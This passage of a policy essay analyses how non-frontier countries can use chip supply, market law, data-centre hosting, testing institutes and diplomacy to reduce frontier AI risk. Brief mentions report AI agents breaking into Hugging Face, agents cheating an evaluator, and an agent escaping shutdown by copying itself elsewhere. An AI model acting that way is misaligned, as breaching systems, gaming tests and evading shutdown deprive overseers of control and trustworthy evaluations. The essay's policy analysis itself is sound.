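A direct measure would need to state the gain, the danger and the odds, and then vary the odds. For example:

> Suppose a new kind of AI would double the income of an average family in your country within ten years. There is also a 1 in 100 chance that it would kill everyone in the world. Should it go ahead?

The interviewer would ask people who said yes about a higher risk, such as 1 in 20, and people who said no about a lower one, such as 1 in 1,000 and then 1 in 100,000. If 60% accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 40% accepted 1 in 100, the median person's highest acceptable risk would lie between the two. The interviewer should start different people at different odds, because the first number mentioned tends to pull later answers towards it.

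Small probabilities are hard to picture, so interviewers could show a sheet with one red dot among 1,000 black ones and check that people know which of two risks is larger. The answer scale must also allow for small numbers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked Americans for the chance of extinction on a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. A zero could therefore mean that someone saw no risk, saw a risk as small as 0.01%, or had not moved the slider.

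Changing one detail of a survey question at a time for random groups would test the competing views. If cutoffs fell when only Americans received the gains, people would be considering their own country's share, as the models assume. If cutoffs rose when people's own government had to consent first, they would value having a say, separately from the size of the risk. Replacing extinction with a permanent loss of human control would show whether people consider the two equally bad, as Jones's formula has to assume. If as many people refused a 1 in 100,000 risk as refused a 1 in 100 risk, they would be rejecting the gamble itself, and no cutoff could describe what they want.

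## How countries outside the race can influence its risks

Public opinion in Kenya or Brazil affects an AI developer in California only if those countries' governments have a way to act on it. *Leverage* here means a non-frontier country's ability to change how much risk a frontier country takes. Some countries have a lot of it. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan provide the chip industry with products and services that neither frontier country can yet fully replace, and the European Union can bar a product from a market of 450 million people.

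Slowing AI development doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A company with fewer chips trains its next model later but may test it no better, while a company that has to let outsiders test its model may find a dangerous fault, fix it and still release the model on time. Pressure that holds back only one frontier country may also help the other catch up, which can raise the world's risk, as in Gan's model of a leader and a follower.

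| Lever | Main holders | Likely effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines and chips | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Slows it, sometimes after years |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Nordic countries and others | Speeds it up if offered, slows it slightly if withheld |
| Market access and law | European Union, and large markets such as India | Makes models on sale there safer |
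| Talent and safety testing | Britain, Canada, Singapore and others | Makes models safer if developers cooperate |
| Joint diplomacy | Any group of countries | Depends on whether it produces rules |

### When a threat works

A threat changes a developer's mind only if

*q* × *C* > *G*

where *G* is what the developer expects to gain by taking an extra risk, *C* is the cost that the threatening country can impose, and *q* is how likely the developer thinks the country is to go through with it.

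Suppose an American company could earn an extra $20 billion by skipping six months of safety testing, and the EU threatens to ban its products for two years if it does. If European sales are worth $15 billion a year, the ban would cost the company $30 billion. The company would complete the testing only if it thought the EU was more than two-thirds likely to impose the ban. If it could make up half of the lost sales elsewhere, even a certain ban would not deter it. A company that is short of computing power can easily make up those sales, because it can use the chips that served Europeans to serve other customers.

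The EU must also be able to bear its own losses from a ban. Suppose the ban would cost Europeans $50 billion, and skipping the tests would raise the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. That added risk amounts to 45,000 expected deaths in the EU, or $225 billion at $5 million per death, so the threat is worth making. But once the company has released the model, a ban would still cost $50 billion and couldn't undo most of the risk. The company can foresee this and skip the tests anyway, expecting the EU to back down. Threats are more believable when a law obliges officials to carry them out.

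Small demands are much easier to enforce. Letting outside testers in for three weeks might cost the company $500 million. A $1.5 billion fine with a 50% chance of being imposed would be enough to make it agree, but not nearly enough to make it accept a six-month delay. If a government thinks the winner of the race will take everything, no trade penalty is likely to deter it.

Withholding chips can work without persuading anyone. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and threatening harm until the other side hands it over. Withholding chips resembles the first, because a developer that cannot get them has to train a smaller model, whatever it thinks of the risk.

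### Chipmaking machines and chips

The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. According to a description quoted in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026), lasers in the machines hit tiny droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second, creating a plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss then direct the plasma's light, and a speck of tin on them can ruin the process.

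TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory used with those chips, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking.

A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines would have little effect on the next few AI models. Machines already in factories would keep running for some time, though they need spare parts and ASML's engineers, and new machines take many months to add to the supply of chips. Taiwan could cut supplies much faster, because Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make them. Neither country could take back the chips already in data centres, and developers would keep finding ways to use them more efficiently.

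Governments have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment before, but against China and largely at American request. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted other chipmaking equipment too. These controls probably help explain China's small share of the world's computing power, but Chinese companies still reached the frontier of AI development. The controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own machines. A Chinese prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light in 2025, though it had not yet made working chips.

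Since China already cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, a new embargo would mainly hurt factories that serve American AI companies. The United States could retaliate severely. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and the Netherlands and Japan are American allies. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the US government could stop ASML's production.

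China can retaliate as well. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order after seven weeks.

Free-riding weakens this leverage further. Suppose stopping ASML's exports for a year would cost the Netherlands $25 billion and lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. That would avoid 1,800 expected Dutch deaths, worth $18 billion at $10 million each, so a selfish Dutch government would refuse. Across the EU, the same embargo would avoid 45,000 expected deaths, worth $450 billion. The other members could easily afford to compensate the Dutch, but each would prefer the rest to pay. One country's sacrifice may even benefit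 a competitor in an allied country. For example, if South Korea withheld memory chips, the American company Micron could sell its own at higher prices.

Suppliers could make better use of this leverage by attaching conditions to sales. They could require buyers to report where their chips are and to admit inspectors, which would help governments verify a limit on training. Honest buyers could comply with little trouble, so these conditions would be easier to enforce than an embargo. Even so, Farrell warns that everyone becomes less secure when every country tries to exploit its position in the supply chain. Such an intricate industry depends on suppliers trusting that their partners won't cut them off.

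### Energy and data-centre sites

AI data centres need large amounts of electricity, land and money, which countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Norway can offer. Because a host government has legal power over the data centres on its territory, it could require companies to report what they train there, let inspectors in and shut down any system that behaved dangerously. Shutting down a data centre in Abu Dhabi would help if an agent running there got out of control, but not if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

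Developers can usually build somewhere else, and few projects depend on a site outside the United States and China. When Ireland's grid operator made it very hard to connect new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s, companies kept building them elsewhere. A host that sets strict safety conditions may lose the next project to a neighbour with weaker ones.

Gulf states need American permission to import the most advanced American chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one of the AI superpowers among four strategies for countries in this position. Alignment gives a country advanced technology quickly and without the full cost of developing it. However, Chatham House warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. The junior partner may also have to accept the superpower's standards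 and values when they conflict with its own.

Forethought suggests that countries could build secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. It thinks both sides would benefit, since a company with sites abroad would have more bargaining power with the American government. The deal is less attractive for safety, because it would add computing power to the race, give thieves more places to steal a model's weights from, and make it harder for Washington to restrain a reckless company.

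### Market access and law

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information about their data, let them object to its use in training, and added an age check. Italy, a medium-sized country, got a quick result because the changes cost OpenAI much less than losing the Italian market would have.

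The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. By default, these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

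Under European rules, the largest fine for a company with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. That should be enough to make the company complete paperwork, run tests and report incidents, but if it stood to gain many billions by taking a risk, the power to withdraw its model would matter more. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so if the rules forced a company to fix a fault, people in Kenya would benefit too.

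The law has much less power over a system that an American company trains and uses only in the United States. OpenAI was still training and testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about products on sale in Europe could easily apply too late to prevent a similar break-in. A company can also launch a model elsewhere before releasing it in Europe.

The developer's government may retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A law binds officials more firmly than a diplomatic threat, but a government under pressure can still repeal it or enforce it leniently.

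Countries that want American AI also find it hard to threaten to refuse it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The American government also barred OpenAI from releasing its newest model publicly. It later lifted both restrictions, but it had shown that it could cut off other countries' access, and those that had built public services on these models would have had the most to lose.

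India has an enormous number of users, but most pay little or nothing, which also limits its leverage. Banning a chatbot there would cost its developer far less revenue than one might expect from the country's population. India could hurt a company more by excluding it from government contracts or favouring a competitor.

### Talent and safety testing

In 2023 Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI, and Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea soon founded their own. These institutes test whether models have dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and whether users can get around their safeguards. An institute can change a developer's decisions by finding a fault the developer had missed, or by giving regulators and customers a reason to be cautious about the model.

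Developers generally decide how much access to give testers, and can release a model despite a bad result. Tests also miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for, and OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator. An institute would be much more powerful if it had a legal right to full access and a government willing to act on its findings. Testing therefore works best when combined with a law such as the AI Act.

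Many leading AI researchers in the United States grew up and studied in China, India, Europe or Canada. Their home governments can't easily stop researchers from leaving, and few democracies would want to try. Paying researchers well to work on safety at home is more realistic. A government can do this without anyone's permission, and it gives frontier countries no reason to retaliate. The results are useful to everyone, including countries that paid nothing. But safety research can also speed up AI development, because customers buy more from a developer whose systems they can trust.

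### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders signed that day, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

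Besides mandatory testing, the leaders wanted companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region had trusted expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such meetings would give exposed countries a chance to object while a dangerous system was still under development.

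Two days later, France used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold what the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibility for peace because it was spreading expertise that could help people carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks. According to Shang and Tan, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control it. He wanted countries to write common rules through the UN.

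The United States, through Michael Kratsios, rejected both a pause and global governance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him offering allies a share of the benefits instead.

China supported the UN as the main place to govern AI, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology. Xinhua reported that he criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had helped to set up in Shanghai. China opposes the Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment, the strongest measure that countries outside the race have used against it, and could use the same argument against them.

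Russia objected to the Council as the venue. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western countries had too much weight there and that Africa, Asia and Latin America had too little. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that he preferred specialised forums, such as the group in Geneva that had just agreed a report on autonomous weapons. He accepted that human control should include timely intervention and the ability to deactivate a system, but wanted each state to decide how to ensure that control.

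The company leaders who spoke asked for more regulation than the American government did. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Xinhua reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a narrow agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, a system for verifying countries' commitments, and common tests with a way to notify others of dangerous incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do.

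The meeting was a briefing, and it imposed no duties on anyone. The American veto also makes a binding resolution unlikely.

### What the Paris Declaration requires

On 9 November, nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The countries were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The United States and China, the two countries at the frontier of AI development, did not sign, nor did Google or any Chinese developer.

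| | Call, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate" |
| Shutdown | No specific promise | Developers promise ways to shut down models within their control, including during training |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories commit to reporting and early warning, and will explore a cooperation mechanism |
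| New institution | UN members should explore one | None proposed |
| Harm across borders | No specific mention | Governments recognise a need to clarify who is responsible |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None |

The sentence on cross-border harm comes closest to addressing the concerns of exposed countries. In it, governments recognise that laws should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, both to protect those affected, "including where harm crosses borders", and to give AI companies legal certainty. But nobody accepts liability in it, and it creates no court or compensation fund. A Kenyan hospital harmed by an American company's AI could not sue under it. Still, nine governments, including Britain and Japan, have now acknowledged that the existing rules on responsibility need attention.

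The promise about shutdown mechanisms is more specific, and it covers training and internal use, which a law about products on sale could miss. But it applies only to operations the developer controls, so it would not cover copies of a model that others had downloaded or that had escaped. Many of the other promises leave developers free to do what they already do. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak.

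A limited search found no developer that had announced, by early December, that it was delaying a model, cancelling a training run or adding a new shutdown system because of the Call or the Declaration. A month or two is too short to judge changes inside a company, and better incident reporting might not be visible until the next serious incident. By comparison, the American government changed two companies' release plans almost immediately in June. The Declaration shows that outside governments can win promises from American companies without Washington's agreement, though Washington could overrule those companies.

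The countries with the most physical leverage over AI development have not tied it to their diplomatic demands. The Netherlands signed both texts and Japan signed the second, but neither text mentions chipmaking equipment. Taiwan and South Korea were not among the Call's original signatories and did not sign the Declaration.

On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. Gideon Rachman judged in his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that they had agreed nothing of significance. Five days later, Fu Cong again opposed technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security at the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Neither the United States nor China had moved noticeably closer to accepting limits that other countries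 helped to set.

### What analysts expect from middle powers

"Middle powers" are countries such as Canada, Japan and Brazil, which have some international influence but are not superpowers. Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that these countries' best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", which is how much better the best systems are than open or cheap alternatives.

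| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and the United States sharply restricts access to them. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the chip supply chain would be most valuable here, because it might deter Washington from cutting a country off. They recommend looking for such positions now, since these take years to build and would help in almost every scenario.

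That is good advice for keeping access, but a threat meant to reduce risk would be least likely to work in the same scenario. The United States would expect enormous gains from pressing ahead, so outsiders would have to impose enormous losses. They would also have to choose what to ask for, because a country that uses its chipmaking machines to demand access to the newest model can't easily use them at the same time to demand that nobody build it.

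In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought adds that widespread use would make it more costly for AI companies to cut a country off. The companies would lose more revenue, but heavy use also makes the country's own threats harder to carry out. A government whose hospitals run on an American model would find it very hard to ban that model over a safety dispute.

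Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful about joint action. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that middle powers together can preserve a meaningful choice. A group could share the cost of an embargo, leave a developer fewer markets to switch to and make retaliation harder. Countries that specialise in one part of the supply chain, an option Chatham House describes, could support this if they coordinated.

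Elbridge Colby, a senior American defence official, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for aligning with one another, as GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports. He has an interest in saying so, since the United States has more influence over countries that deal with it one at a time. But Duclos, in *In Search of the Middle Powers*, also blames these countries' slow progress mainly on their own failure to organise and promote a common agenda. Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

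The autumn's diplomacy gives some support to both sides. Twenty countries as different as Kazakhstan and Iceland agreed on a text that neither frontier government had signed. They could agree partly because signing required almost no sacrifice, and they would find it much harder to agree on an embargo or a serious market ban.

Most of this debate concerns fairly rich countries. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan challenged the assumption that the global South can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe, arguing that India, Singapore and certain coalitions could matter a good deal. Three of their four claims rest on how companies build and use advanced models, and the other rests on southern countries' past role in making international rules.

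The claim about rule-making has the better evidence so far. Southern countries supplied most of the votes for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, Vanuatu took climate change to the International Court of Justice, and Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed the Call at its launch. These efforts gave small countries more influence over the content of the rules than over whether powerful countries followed them.

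The poorest countries have less economic leverage. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and restricted exports in 2025, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so a cut-off would hurt carmakers far more than AI developers. India has more leverage because it has a huge market, many skilled engineers and influence over other governments in the Global South. But its government has defended every nation's right to develop its own models, and may prefer to use that leverage to catch up with the frontier countries rather than to slow them down.
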